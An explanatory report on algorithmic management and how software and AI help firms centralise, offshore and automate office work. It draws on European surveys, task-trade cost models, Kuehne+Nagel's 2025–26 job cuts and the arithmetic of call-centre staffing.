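# Algorithmic management and the use of AI to move jobs to lower-cost locations

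## What it means to move and manage jobs by software

Algorithmic management is the use of software to plan, assign, monitor or evaluate work, in place of or alongside a human manager. Ride-hailing and food-delivery apps are a familiar example, in which a program picks the driver for each order, follows the trip and records the customer's rating. *Implications of algorithmic management for work, employment and social dialogue* (Riso, Adăscăliței and Oosterwijk, 2025), a literature review for the EU agency Eurofound, traces the term to Lee and colleagues, who introduced it in 2015 to describe how ride-hailing companies ran a workforce without conventional supervision. The practice has older roots in bureaucracies, which have long sorted people by fixed procedure, and in Taylorism, which split work into routine steps about a century ago. Computers allowed it to be used on a larger scale, and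 the pandemic increased demand for tools that supervise people at a distance.

Warehouses, banks and offices now use such tools too, which affects where employers locate jobs. A manager who can forecast, divide, assign and check work through a screen has less reason to be in the same building as the staff, or even the same country. The employer may then find it worthwhile to consolidate the jobs in a cheaper place or to have software do the work instead of people, depending largely on relative costs.

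### The five functions of a manager

Eurofound's *Platform work* (2025) divides management into the five functions that the theorists Koontz and O'Donnell distinguished: planning, organising, staffing, directing and controlling. Software is used in each. In planning, a delivery platform's program predicts demand from past orders, weather and traffic. In organising, a freelancing site identifies the skills in a client's request and shows the client only the freelancers who match. In staffing, software checks an applicant's documents and scores the application. In directing, two Swedish logistics companies in the review by Riso and colleagues replaced the manager's picking list with a handheld device that shows each worker detailed instructions. In controlling, a program compares delivery times with a standard and uses the result when it assigns the next job.

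Planning, in the sense of choosing goals and writing rules, has been the hardest part of management to hand over to software. *The Algorithmic Management of Work and its Implications in Different Contexts* (Baiocco, Fernández-Macías and colleagues, 2022) argued that people must do this before an algorithm can follow the rules, and that even delivery platforms need people to maintain the system and deal with odd cases. The argument rested partly on the claim that software able to design its own rules existed only in science fiction. That claim is now outdated, but the paper's description of practice has held up better. In a European Commission survey of companies, reported by The Brussels Times in *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026), most firms said that people still make the decisions, and full automation stood at 2%. More usually, a program proposes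 the shifts and a manager approves them, as described in *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace* (De Micheli, Dente and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Parliament.

Much of this software is not AI. A rule-based system follows instructions that a programmer wrote. In Eurofound's example, it sends a request to a worker who is within a mile of the client. An AI-based system learns from past data, and might estimate how likely a worker is to finish on time. Engineers can usually trace why a rule-based system made a choice, but often cannot do so for an AI-based one. The distinction matters for law, since some European rules cover only AI, and for any claim that "AI" moved a job. According to *The AI Act may not reach most workplace surveillance* (Stan, 2026), most of the tools that employers reported in a large survey by the OECD, an organisation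 of mostly rich countries, are not AI.

Baiocco and colleagues found that algorithmic management tends to centralise knowledge and control, which bears directly on location. A local supervisor's knowledge of customers, routes and busy hours goes into a database that somebody in another city can use. They also found that it blurs the organisation's boundaries, which plausibly makes it easier to hand work to a contractor, though neither effect obliges a firm to move any work.

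### Four changes that announcements mix

Companies often announce several changes at once under a single name such as "transformation", and four of them need separate definitions.

Centralisation moves work from many sites to one or a few. The jobs may stay in the same country and with the same employer. Offshoring moves existing work to another country, either within the firm or to a supplier. Outsourcing moves work to another company, which may be nearby. Automation, in the Eurofound definition that Riso and colleagues use, replaces labour with machines for some types of task. Of the four, only automation reduces the human work a task needs.

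A company can centralise, offshore, outsource and automate jobs at the same time. Suppose a retailer employs 100 payroll clerks in offices in Lyon, Leeds and Turin. It closes all three offices and opens a shared service centre in Poland (one site that does administrative work for the company's offices in many countries). A contractor runs the centre with 60 clerks, and new software checks the timesheets that the other 40 used to check. The retailer has centralised, offshored and outsourced 60 jobs and automated 40. A press release that attributed all 100 job cuts to AI would be wrong about 60 of them, though all 100 original clerks lose their jobs either way. The simplest way to find out how many jobs moved is to count the jobs at the destination, where there are now 60.

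### How common the tools are

Estimates of the share of European firms that use algorithmic management range from 14.5% to 79%. Nearly all of this variation comes from differences in what each survey counted.

The most widely circulated figure in 2025 was that one in four European workplaces uses algorithms or AI to automate decisions that managers traditionally made. Desmarais reported it in *1 in 4 European workplaces make decisions with algorithms and AI*. The figure comes from the European Commission's *Study exploring the context, challenges, opportunities, and trends in algorithmic management* (2025), whose evidence stops in September 2023.

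The later headline figure, 42% in October 2026, measures something different from the earlier one, so the difference between them is not evidence of a trend. The 42% is the share of companies using "AI and algorithmic management", which the survey asked about together. The survey, reported by The Brussels Times, covered small, medium-sized and somewhat larger companies. The subtitle of *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* (Aloisi and De Stefano, 2026) sets the 42% beside employers' distrust of AI for staffing decisions, which could give the impression that the figure refers to those decisions. The most common use was customer service and client relations, at 47% of the users, and a chatbot that answers customers does not manage workers. Only 36% of the users monitored performance or productivity with the tools, and 30% used them for logistics, planning and staff scheduling,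 which is about 15% and 13% of all the companies surveyed.

Two further sources draw on surveys of workers. Eurofound's *Algorithmic management in European workplaces* (2026) uses the agency's 2024 survey of working conditions, and *Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in the EU* (2025) presents a survey by the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's research service.

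| Survey | Who answered | What counted | Share | Reported by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU-OSHA enterprise survey, 2024 | Establishments, all EU countries | Machines or computers that allocate tasks, hours or shifts, or that monitor performance or behaviour | 14.5% | De Micheli and colleagues |
| OECD employer survey, 2024 | Managers in France, Germany, Italy and Spain, in firms with 20 or more employees | Any software that partly or fully automates instructing, monitoring or evaluating workers | 79% | Riso and colleagues |
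| Eurobarometer, 2026 | Small, medium-sized and mid-cap companies | AI and algorithmic management, customer service included | 42% | The Brussels Times |
| Eurobarometer 554, 2024 | Workers | Digital technologies, including AI, in managing staff at a current or previous workplace | 51.3% | De Micheli and colleagues |
| Working conditions survey, 2024 | Employees | A computer program monitors performance / allocates tasks / sets hours | 19% / 18% / 10% | Eurofound |
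| AIM-WORK, 2024–25 | Workers | Automatic systems with little or no human input allocate hours / tasks | 24% / 21% | Joint Research Centre |

Estimates of how common algorithmic management is depend heavily on how the survey questions are worded. In the same year, 16.5% of German establishments reported it to EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety agency, while 78% of German firms reported it to the OECD. EU-OSHA asked workplaces of many sizes two narrow questions. The OECD left out the smallest firms, asked about a long list of tools and accepted partial automation, so a firm counted even if its software only logged working time. Country rankings also differ between surveys. Denmark ranks first in the working conditions survey, with 70.1% of workers affected, but is below the EU average in the 2024 Eurobarometer, at 47%.

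That 70.1% comes from a series in which De Micheli and colleagues put the EU average at 42.3% of workers, a figure unrelated to the earlier 42%. The 42.3% is hard to reconcile with the much lower figures that Eurofound draws from the same survey. Riso and colleagues give the shares for all workers as 18% for monitoring, 16% for tasks and 10% for hours, counting people who answered "to a large extent" or "to some extent". Those shares add up to 44%, so 42.3% could be the share with at least one of the three only if hardly anyone had two. More likely, the 42.3% also includes people who chose the weakest positive answer on the scale.

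The worker surveys with specific questions are the most useful for studying how jobs are moved. They suggest that software allocates tasks for roughly one in five European workers and monitors the performance of about as many. Eurofound finds the practice most common among clerical workers, technicians and machine operators, and in finance, information and communications, and transport. Clerical work in those industries is also the sort that companies put into shared service centres. This overlap only suggests a link between algorithmic management and relocation, since the survey questions that Riso and colleagues list do not cover relocation.

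### Comparing the costs of a task

For a task such as matching invoices to orders, a firm can pay someone at home, pay someone abroad, or run software. Let *w* be the cost of an hour of home labour, *w\** the cost of an hour of foreign labour, and *s* the cost of software that does the same amount of work. Distance makes the foreign option more expensive through handovers, misunderstandings, rework, extra supervision and time differences. To account for this, we multiply *w\** by a coordination factor *c*, which is 1 if distance adds no cost and 1.5 if it adds 50%.

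The firm then compares *w*, *c × w\** and *s*:

- if *w* is the lowest, the task stays where it is;
- if *c × w\** is the lowest, the task moves abroad;
- if *s* is the lowest, the firm automates the task.

The comparison between home and abroad comes from *Trading Tasks* (Grossman and Rossi-Hansberg, 2008), which proposed that economists analyse trade in tasks as well as trade in finished goods. In the model, some tasks are more costly than others to do from a distance. A firm in effect ranks tasks from easiest to hardest to offshore and moves them in that order until it reaches the task for which *c × w\** equals *w*. It keeps the remaining tasks at home. Cheaper communication lowers *c*, so the firm offshores more tasks.

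Their best-known result is that every group of workers at home can gain when *c* falls. The firm saves on the tasks it had already moved as well as on the new ones. Like an improvement in technology, this makes production cheaper, so the firm can expand and may want more of the people who do the remaining tasks. Grossman and Rossi-Hansberg call this the productivity effect. It works against the more obvious effect, that foreign workers now do what home workers did. The model assumes that displaced people find other work at the going wage, which is a strong assumption for someone like a payroll clerk in Leeds.

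The original model doesn't include software, but it is easy to add. In an invented example, home labour costs 30 an hour and foreign labour costs 10, which a coordination factor of 1.5 raises to 15. If software costs 20, foreign labour is still the cheapest option, so the firm moves the task abroad. If the price of software drops to 8, the firm automates the task and the foreign job disappears too.

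In this sum, AI can lower *c* by translating messages, guiding an inexperienced worker through a procedure or checking finished work that a supervisor would otherwise have to read. It can also lower *s* by doing the task. A second invented task, which needs a lot of contact with local customers and starts with a factor of 3.5, shows how much the results differ.

| What AI changes | Home labour | Foreign labour | Software | Result |
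| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing yet | 30 | 10 × 3.5 = 35 | 40 | Stays at home |
| Coordination only | 30 | 10 × 2 = 20 | 40 | Moves abroad |
| Software only | 30 | 10 × 3.5 = 35 | 18 | Automated |
| Both | 30 | 10 × 2 = 20 | 18 | Automated |

Theory alone does not settle whether AI increases offshoring, because the answer depends on whether the cost of distance or the price of software falls further, and when. With these wages, the foreign worker is the cheapest option only while *c* is below 3 and *c × 10* is below the price of software. Once software costs less than 10, better coordination cannot keep the job abroad, because the foreign wage alone is higher. AI may also make the home worker faster. If an assistant program halves the time a task takes, the home cost falls from 30 to 15. But a colleague abroad with the same program also gets faster, so the home worker becomes cheaper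 relative to the foreign one only if the program helps the home worker more.

The comparison leaves out the cost of the move, which can change which option is cheaper. In the first example, the firm saves 15 an hour by going abroad, or 24,000 a year for a job of 1,600 hours. If severance pay, recruitment and a few months of running both sites cost 30,000 per job, the firm needs 15 months to recover the money. If it expects software to do the job for 8 an hour within a year, it would do better to keep the home worker until then, so the prospect of automation can discourage offshoring.

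Tasks also depend on one another. *Task Trade Between Similar Countries* (Grossman and Rossi-Hansberg, 2012) presents a later model, which assumes that each task benefits others performed nearby, and finds that the tasks with the highest offshoring costs may not move at all. Most jobs combine tasks of that kind with others that would be easy to move, and a firm that wants to move the easy ones has to separate them from the rest of the job first.

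## Dividing a job into tasks: freight forwarding desks

Freight forwarders arrange transport for other companies' goods. Most own few ships or aircraft and buy space from carriers instead. Their office staff agree prices, book space, prepare documents and sort out problems, so nearly everything they handle is information. A forwarding desk is therefore a good example of how a firm can separate the tasks that are easy to move from the rest of a job.

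### One shipment, step by step

Suppose a German manufacturer wants to send a container of pumps to Chicago, and one employee in the forwarder's Hamburg branch handles the shipment throughout. The employee first looks up what shipping lines charge on the route, adds trucking, port fees, surcharges and a margin, and sends the customer a quote. If the customer accepts, the employee books space on a ship and enters the weight, dimensions and collection date. The employee then prepares the customs declaration, which states what the goods are, what they are worth and which country they come from. While the container travels, the employee checks that it has passed each milestone (leaving the factory, entering the port, being loaded onto the ship) and keeps the customer informed. Usually nothing more is needed, but if the ship sails without the container, the employee has to find another route and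 work out whether the delay justifies paying for air freight.

Forwarders keep track of these steps in a transport management system, a shared database with a file for every shipment. The system records at least who did what and when, so managers can see how long a booking takes, how often declarations contain errors and how practice differs between branches. They can then standardise the work, so that branches in Hamburg and Turin enter a booking in the same fields, in the same order and with the same codes. The next person to work on a standard booking doesn't need to know the customer or remember the quote, because the file contains everything they need.

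The system can now separate the booking step from each shipment and queue it with the same step from hundreds of others. People who only do bookings work through the queue, and they can do so from any office with access to the database. A rule sends unusual files to an experienced employee, for instance when the weight on the customs papers differs from the weight in the booking. Software now assigns the work, which used to be a supervisor's job. The manufacturer may never learn that four people in three countries handled the shipment of pumps.

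Kuehne+Nagel, a Swiss company that ranks first worldwide in both sea and air forwarding, has built and kept its own transport management system. On a call with analysts in March 2026, chief executive Stefan Paul said the company had begun to dismantle its regional management in 2024, which left each business unit in charge of its own process worldwide. He called reliable global processes a prerequisite for AI. The company was therefore standardising the work well before it expected much from AI.

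The table below divides each step, for illustration, into a routine part and a harder part. It also lists the AI uses that executives described in March and on Kuehne+Nagel's July call, *S1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026). An AI agent here is a program that carries out several steps on its own.

| Step | Routine part | Harder part | Kuehne+Nagel's AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quote | Look up rates, add surcharges | Price an unusual load | Prices standard one-off requests and passes complex ones to staff; air freight quotes go out twice as fast |
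| Booking | Enter shipment data | Choose between a cheap carrier and a reliable one | Cuts booking time on the customer website from minutes to seconds |
| Customs | Copy values from the invoice | Classify ambiguous goods | Reduces handling time per declaration |
| Tracking | Check milestones | Notice which delay will hurt the customer | Agents have started to check milestones |
| Problems | Log the case, inform the customer | Reroute the goods, settle who pays | Agents handle tickets and monitor temperature-sensitive cargo around the clock |

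The company also uses machine learning in its warehouses to match the number of staff to the expected workload. Alireza Nemati, the chief AI and innovation officer, reported double-digit productivity gains in pilots. All these figures are the company's own, and some measure speed rather than labour. A quote that reaches the customer in half the time may still take the same amount of labour.

Most of the uses involve routine tasks. Marc Zeck, an analyst at the broker Kepler Cheuvreux, asked in March whether AI wouldn't save more by handling disruptions than by handling quotes and bookings. Nemati replied that AI could quickly automate repetitive processes, but that the larger improvements would take longer because the company had to rebuild its workflows around AI.

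### Babbage's principle

The English mathematician Charles Babbage explained in *On the Economy of Machinery and Manufactures* (1832) how splitting a job in this way lowers an employer's wage costs. Adam Smith had already argued that people work faster when they repeat one operation instead of switching between several. Babbage added that an employer who gives one person a whole job has to hire someone who can do the hardest part, and then pays that person's wage for the easy parts too. By dividing the job, the employer can buy only as much of each skill as the work needs.

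Babbage's evidence came from pin-making, where daily wages ranged from 4½ pence for a boy to 6 shillings, 16 times as much, for the man who whitened the pins. Babbage calculated that the pins would have cost three and three-quarter times as much to make if the best-paid man had done every step, even at the specialists' speed.

Babbage thought the principle held for mental work as well. In the 1790s the French engineer Gaspard de Prony had to produce a huge set of mathematical tables. A handful of eminent mathematicians chose the formulas, seven or eight others turned them into instructions, and sixty to eighty people did the additions and subtractions. According to Babbage, nine-tenths of them knew no other arithmetic.

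At a hypothetical forwarding desk, four employees each earn 40 an hour and work eight hours a day. Each spends two hours on work that needs judgement (odd quotes, difficult customs questions, missed ships) and six on routine entry. One expert could do the eight hours of judgement work, and three clerks could do the 24 hours of entry.

| Arrangement | Judgement | Routine entry | Daily cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
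| Four employees do everything | 8 × 40 = 320 | 24 × 40 = 960 | 1,280 |
| One expert, three clerks nearby at 15 | 8 × 40 = 320 | 24 × 15 = 360 | 680 |
| One expert, three clerks abroad at 6 | 8 × 40 = 320 | 24 × 6 = 144 | 464 |

The firm saves 816 by dividing the work and moving the clerks abroad, of which 600 comes from the division and only 216 from the move. Dividing the work also makes the move possible, since a firm that sent the whole job abroad would have to find people there who could handle the difficult customs questions too.

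These calculations leave out the cost of handovers and rework, which arises even when the clerks sit nearby. Having the clerks abroad saves the firm 216, which pays for 5.4 hours of the expert's time. If distance adds more than that to the expert's day, the firm would do better with clerks nearby. The expert in this example has no spare time and nobody to cover holidays, so a real firm would have to pool several desks for the arrangement to work.

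### Whether the remaining jobs need less skill

In the example, average pay for an hour's work falls from 40 to 21.25 when the firm hires clerks nearby, although the expert still earns 40. Harry Braverman thought work under capitalism generally moved in this direction, and his *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974) is the main source of the deskilling thesis. He argued that managers collect workers' knowledge, do the planning themselves, and leave workers to follow instructions, which he called the separation of conception from execution. This makes labour cheaper. It also weakens workers' bargaining position, because an employer can easily replace someone whose job takes a week to learn. Braverman expected office work to follow the same course as factory work.

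Critics objected that Braverman treated one management strategy as if it were the only one. Andrew Friedman, in *Industry and Labour* (1977), pointed out that employers often give skilled staff a good deal of freedom because they depend on their cooperation. Professional and technical jobs also became more common in rich countries after 1974. This growth counts against a general decline in skill, though it doesn't refute Braverman's account of any particular job.

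David Autor and Neil Thompson argued in *Expertise* (2025) that the effect of automation on a job depends on which tasks it removes. If automation removes the easy tasks, the remaining work requires more expertise on average. Fewer people can do it, so wages rise and employment falls. If automation removes the hard tasks, more people can do the remaining work, so wages fall and employment grows. Autor and Thompson found both patterns in four decades of American data. For example, the remaining work of accounting clerks came to require more expertise, while that of inventory clerks came to require less.

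At the invented desk, the expert's job is therefore harder than the old one and the clerks' jobs are easier, so the same office offers evidence for both Braverman and his critics. If software then takes over the entry work, only the expert's job is left. A study that measured skill only among the people still employed would show a rise.

Kuehne+Nagel is removing both simple and expert tasks from its employees' jobs. Its quoting software handles simple requests and leaves complex ones to people, so the remaining work should require more skill. But the company has also built an internal AI knowledge platform that more than 10,000 employees use each month. On the March call, Nemati described it as a way to make "tribal expertise" reusable, so that the whole organisation could draw on the judgement of its best operators. This resembles the collection of knowledge that Braverman described, and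 it could let a less experienced person, possibly in another country, do work that used to require a veteran. Nemati also said that AI would free employees to spend more time with customers. Data on pay and training times in the affected jobs would show which effect is larger, but neither call included any.

Dividing the job can also make it harder to train the next expert. Before the split, new employees learned to recognise a bad declaration by filling in hundreds of ordinary ones, and the firm had four people who could do the difficult work. After the split it has one, and the people filling in ordinary declarations may work on another continent with no route to promotion. The cost table omits this loss because it appears only years later.

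### Kuehne+Nagel's job cuts

Kuehne+Nagel started its savings programme after its operating profit for July to September 2025 fell 37% from a year earlier, to 285 million Swiss francs. That October, Kuehne+Nagel (2025) cited overcapacity in the market and pressure on margins, and set a target of at least 200 million francs in annual savings. The measures included process improvements in central functions and national markets, and "greater use of automation and shared service centres". The company did not give separate savings targets for automation and shared service centres. Swissinfo's *Swiss logistics group Kuehne+Nagel to cut up to 1,500 jobs* put the first estimate of job cuts at 1,000 to 1,500 full-time posts.

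TimesLIVE's *Kuehne+Nagel to cut over 2,000 jobs, weighs impact of Middle East conflict* reported that the company raised the number of job cuts to more than 2,000 on 3 March 2026. The total savings target hadn't changed, but a larger part of it now came from staff. Cutting the posts accounted for 150 million francs of the savings, according to Transport Topics' *Kuehne + Nagel to Cut 2,000 Jobs as War Pressures Markets*, and a spokesperson said the cuts mainly affected white-collar office roles.

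Kuehne+Nagel executives said that the job cuts were mostly related to "tech-enabled efficiencies" and less to soft demand, according to FreightWaves' *Kuehne+Nagel to lay off 2,000 workers amid weak demand, AI push*. They didn't repeat this on the analysts' call that day, where the chief financial officer, Markus Blanka-Graff, said that the cuts were structural and went beyond adjusting staff to freight volume. When Marco Limite, an analyst at Barclays, asked whether AI was behind the larger number of job cuts, Blanka-Graff answered only that the company had not counted on any material productivity gains from AI in 2026.

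It is hard to attribute most of the 2,000 job cuts to AI, because the company had put the measures in place by the end of 2025 and expected the full savings by the end of 2026, but expected material gains from AI only from 2027. In July, Paul told Reuters that the AI programme built on a separate cost-cutting programme (Euronext, *Freight forwarder Kuehne+Nagel lifts 2026 operating profit forecast*). The statement in FreightWaves may still be accurate, because "tech-enabled" can cover ordinary automation and the shared database that lets a distant centre take over a branch's paperwork. Most plausibly, the company cut when it did because profits were poor, and years of standardisation allowed it to cut office posts without expecting to handle less freight.

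Kuehne+Nagel's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) says that operating profit fell 24.9% in 2025, and gives volatile freight rates, inflation and pressure on margins as the background to the programme. But in the third quarter of 2026 operating profit was 435 million francs, 53% higher than a year before, and the company raised its forecast for the third time that year, according to trend.at's *Kühne+Nagel hebt Gewinnziel nach starkem Quartal an* (2026). If the cuts were only a response to a weak market, some of the posts might be expected to come back. The company describes the cuts as structural, which suggests that it doesn't intend to restore them.

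Meanwhile the total workforce grew to 85,407 employees at the end of 2025, 5,192 more than a year earlier. Acquisitions accounted for less than half of the increase (2,319). Kuehne+Nagel also used more temporary staff, equivalent to about 3,500 additional full-time workers. Many of the people who lost their jobs were probably still on the payroll in December, since the company expected to pay most of the one-off costs in 2026. But by mid-2026 it reported about 88,000 employees. Offices could still have had deep cuts, because warehouse staffing was rising at the same time, so the total headcount doesn't show how desk jobs changed.

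The AI programme that followed covers just over 25,000 full-time office posts in sea freight, air freight, sales, finance, IT and human resources, which cost about 1.7 billion francs a year. In July Kuehne+Nagel forecast a productivity gain of at least 5%, equal to the work of some 1,250 people. It expected an annual benefit of 100 to 150 million francs by the end of 2027, not counting any rise in the price of AI services. Blanka-Graff said that the company would rather use the gain to handle more freight with the same staff than cut posts. WiseTech, which sells software to forwarders, predicts that firms will be able to remove half of operational and line-management labour within two years, according to an analyst's note quoted by FreightWaves.

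Asked on the July call when the savings would arrive, management said the quickest gains would come from processes that the company had already standardised and partly automated, and had typically also moved from higher-cost to lower-cost countries. It therefore expected the effect on the number of posts to come somewhat earlier than the effect on costs.

If software takes over half of the routine entry at the invented desk, it replaces 12 hours of work a day. That saves 480 a day if the four original employees do the entry, 180 if clerks nearby do it, and only 72 if clerks abroad do it. The firm therefore now saves least by automating the work that is easiest to automate. At Kuehne+Nagel, some tasks seem to have been offshored first and then automated, and the people most exposed to the first wave of AI may be those who received the jobs in the last round of moves.

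### Where the work went

The company did not say in its October announcement or on the two analysts' calls how many of the 2,000 posts it automated, moved to shared service centres or simply abolished. It also didn't break the posts down by country or say which centres took on work.

The savings figure is weak evidence about whether the company hired cheaper replacements. Savings of 150 million francs on more than 2,000 posts come to at most 75,000 francs per post. The average office post in the AI programme costs about 68,000, and the average across the whole company is 49,000. If the company had replaced every post with a cheaper one and subtracted the replacements' pay, the saving per post would probably be well below the full cost of an average office post, unless the posts were in expensive countries such as Switzerland or Germany. But Blanka-Graff described the programme's savings as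 gross, and he didn't explain whether that leaves out the cost of replacements.

The technology centre that Kuehne+Nagel opened in the Indian city of Chennai in October 2026 could account for at most an eighth of the lost posts, even if everyone hired there replaced an engineer elsewhere. The STAT Trade Times' *Kuehne+Nagel launches new tech centre in India* (2026) reports that about 250 technology professionals should work there by early 2027. They will support the company's digital platforms and expand its engineering capacity, rather than enter bookings or customs declarations. The centre shows that the company is willing to place skilled work as well as routine work in a cheaper country.

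More moves may follow if the company centralises further by reducing its number of offices. In March Blanka-Graff said that it saw further savings in its buildings and network, including the "consolidation of locations", and that it had dealt with staff first because some of those changes take longer.

An outsider would need headcounts by location and function from before and after the programme to trace where the work went. Country totals would not be enough, because jobs at a new warehouse in Poland could hide the loss of a Polish back office or be mistaken for the arrival of one.

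### Other forwarders and carriers

The Danish shipping and logistics company Maersk announced a similar cut a month before Kuehne+Nagel raised its own. Eurofound's *Mærsk, Internal restructuring in World* (2026) records about 1,000 planned job losses in corporate and administrative functions, out of a workforce of around 100,000. They affect the Copenhagen headquarters and regional and national offices, including Hamburg, but no breakdown by country is given. The stated reasons are a simpler organisation, higher productivity and cost discipline ahead of overcapacity and falling freight rates. They don't include AI or automation. Kuehne+Nagel put technology at the centre of its explanation, but Maersk announced similar office cuts in the same weak market without citing it, which is a reason to be careful with Kuehne+Nagel's explanation.

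Expeditors, an American forwarder, comes closer to publishing what an outsider would need. It reports its number of full-time employees by region with its quarterly results, and lists information systems staff separately. These figures could show a steady shift of staff from Europe to Asia. They would not show a move from Germany to Poland, and they don't separate the people who enter customs declarations from everyone else in the region.

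## Forecasting and pooling demand in one staffed centre

Once a firm has turned a job into a queue of standard tasks, it must decide how many people should work on it at each hour of the day. Call centres have the most developed methods for this, because they can't produce their service in advance. Koole and Li (2021) point out in *A practice-oriented overview of call center workforce planning* that a factory can build up stock before a busy season, but a call centre often has to answer within 20 seconds. It therefore keeps more people on duty than the calls require, and planners try to keep that surplus small. Many shared service centres work the same way.

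### From a forecast to a schedule

Workforce planning software goes through four steps.

| Step | Inputs | Output | What people decide |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forecast | Past calls, trend, season, holidays, marketing campaigns | Expected calls and call length for each quarter-hour | Which events to include, and whether to accept the result |
| Staffing | Forecast, service target | Agents needed in each quarter-hour | How long customers may wait |
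| Shifts | Agents needed, contracts, permitted shifts, expected absences | A schedule for each agent | Which shifts are acceptable and whose preferences count |
| Changes on the day | Actual calls and absences | New tasks or hours | Whether to switch people to other work, call them in or send them home |

A common way to forecast is to scale last year's figure by recent growth. Suppose a support desk took 1,300 calls on the matching Monday a year ago, and it took 10% more calls last week than in the same week a year earlier. The forecast for this Monday is 1,430. If 2.1% of a Monday's calls normally arrive between 10:00 and 10:15, the desk should expect 30 in that quarter-hour. At five minutes each, they add up to 150 minutes of work in 15 minutes, so the workload is 10, the number of agents those calls would keep busy.

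The forecaster then adjusts for events such as a holiday or an advertising campaign. Koole and Li found that managers want to know the reasons behind a forecast and won't act on one that isn't explained. When Koole and Li wrote, most call centres still forecast with a homemade spreadsheet or by judgement, so much of this planning involved no AI. Newer products automate more of it, and Kuehne+Nagel's warehouse pilots use machine learning for a similar purpose. Amazon Connect, a call-centre program from Amazon's cloud computing business AWS, revises its short-term forecast every night. A person can review the new version before publishing it to the schedulers, according to AWS's *Forecasting in Amazon Connect*.

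Shifts are difficult to build because demand changes by the quarter-hour, while people work for hours at a stretch. The software looks for the cheapest combination of permitted shifts that covers the need, then assigns people to them. Some centres let the longest-serving agents choose first. The shifts a firm permits affect who bears the cost of quiet periods. If a centre needs 14 people at ten o'clock and 8 at two, and every shift lasts eight hours, the firm pays for some idle time. Permitting two-hour shifts moves that cost to the agents, who go unpaid when they aren't needed.

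Planners also have to allow for people who don't turn up. Since August 2026, managers have been able to enter expected absences into Amazon Connect's schedules. AWS's *Amazon Connect Customer now supports unplanned shrinkage in agent schedules* (2026) gives an example in which the projected service level drops from 90% to 85% if a tenth of the agents due at 8 a.m. log in late.

During the day, managers cancel a training session when calls pile up, or move agents to email when few come in. Koole and Li found that they often did this without any prediction for the rest of the day. *Forecasting time series of inhomogeneous Poisson processes* (2008) had already used records from an American bank's call centre to illustrate how updating the forecast during the day can make staffing more accurate. AWS's *Amazon Connect now offers intraday forecasts* (2024) announced predictions that refresh every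 15 minutes, so managers can see how long a lull is expected to last before moving people to other work.

The forecast is also useful for outsourcing. Many companies send some of their calls to an outside supplier, and Koole and Li describe short-term planning as starting with the decision about how many calls to send. A company with a forecast for every quarter-hour can outsource a precise share of the work without closing any of its own desks.

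### Why a workload of 10 takes more than 10 people

Ten agents could handle a workload of 10 only if calls arrived at even intervals and all lasted exactly five minutes. Real calls bunch together, and an agent who is idle at 10:03 can't save those minutes for the rush at 10:12.

Planners usually estimate the resulting delays with Erlang C, a formula named after the Danish engineer Agner Krarup Erlang, who studied telephone exchanges about a century ago. It assumes that calls arrive at random around a steady average, that their lengths vary at random, that agents take callers in order, and that nobody hangs up. If *R* is the workload and *s* the number of agents, the probability that a caller has to wait is

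P(wait) = A / (A + B)

where A = (R^s / s!) × s / (s − R), and B is the sum of R^k / k! for every *k* from 0 to s − 1. B gives the weight of all the situations in which at least one agent is free, and A the weight of those in which every agent is busy. The formula needs *s* to be larger than *R*, because otherwise the queue grows without limit.

If there are enough calls to keep 10 agents continuously busy and 14 are on duty, the Erlang C formula gives a caller a 17% chance of waiting. With calls averaging five minutes, 87% of callers get through within 20 seconds, which meets the common target of 80%. With 13 agents, only 77% do, so the centre needs 14 to meet the target.

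Koole and Li list several faults in the method. It ignores callers who hang up and so shorten the queue for everyone else. It also ignores the short unscheduled breaks agents take, which affect waiting times a lot. Finally, the formula predicts an average, so a centre that staffs exactly to its target will miss it on roughly half of all days unless managers step in.

The square-root staffing rule is a simpler approximation:

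staff = R + β√R

Here β is a service factor that a firm raises to shorten waits. The second term is spare capacity, and van Leeuwaarden, Mathijsen and Zwart (2017), in *Economies-of-scale in resource sharing systems*, explain that it is about as large as the natural fluctuation in demand. At a desk with a workload of 10, the number of calls in progress typically varies by about √10, or 3. The total across five such desks varies by about √50, or 7, rather than by 16, because a rush at one desk often coincides with a quiet spell at another.

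### Five desks or one pool

Suppose a firm has five country desks, each with a workload of 10, and uses a service factor of 1. Each desk needs 10 + 3.2 people, rounded up to 14. One team that takes all the calls has a workload of 50 and needs 50 + 7.1 people, rounded up to 58.

| Arrangement | Staff | Hourly cost at a wage of 30 | Hourly cost at a wage of 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Five separate desks | 70 | 2,100 | 700 |
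| One pooled team | 58 | 1,740 | 580 |

Pooling at home saves 360 an hour, and moving the pooled team to a site where the wage is 10 saves another 1,160. If the firm moved the desks first, the move would save 1,400 and pooling only 120. In either order, the wage gap accounts for most of the saving. Pooling therefore gives the firm a reason to gather the work in one centre, whose location depends largely on wages.

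Rounding exaggerates the gain a little, since about three of the 12 posts disappear only because the firm rounds up once instead of five times. But Erlang C gives 57 people for the pool at the 80% target, one fewer than the rule.

Customers do slightly better under the pooled arrangement. A few more of them have to wait (19% instead of 17%), but the average wait falls from 13 seconds to 7. The agents work harder, spending 86% of their time on calls instead of 71%, and their average pause between five-minute calls shrinks from two minutes to 48 seconds.

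The saving comes from a single queue in which any free agent can take the next call. The agents could work in several offices or at home, as long as the phone system connects them. A firm that wants a single building has to justify it with other savings, such as rent or supervision.

Pooling also saves proportionally less as the pools get larger. Pooling the five desks cuts staff by 17%, but joining five pools of 50 into one of 250 would cut staff by only 8%, from 290 to 266. A company that has already centralised each region therefore gains less from a single worldwide centre, unless wages there are much lower.

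### Language divides the pool

If each of the five desks serves customers in a different language, putting them in the same building doesn't create a pool. German callers still queue while the Italian speakers have nothing to do, and the firm still needs 70 people. Making a small share of the agents multilingual solves part of the problem. Koole and Li cite research in which a mix of 80% specialists and 20% fully flexible agents worked surprisingly well in many situations.

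Live machine translation could do the same for agents who speak only one language. Fisher (2026), in *Can Zendesk Cut Multilingual Contact Center Costs With AI?*, describes a tool from the customer service software company Zendesk that provides two-way translation of phone calls between 13 languages. A company can then send a Spanish-speaking caller to whoever knows most about billing or fraud, instead of to the Spanish queue. Zendesk planned to open the tool to selected customers in October 2026. That version doesn't work on transferred or multi-party calls, and Zendesk warns that accuracy and delay vary with accent, language and line quality.

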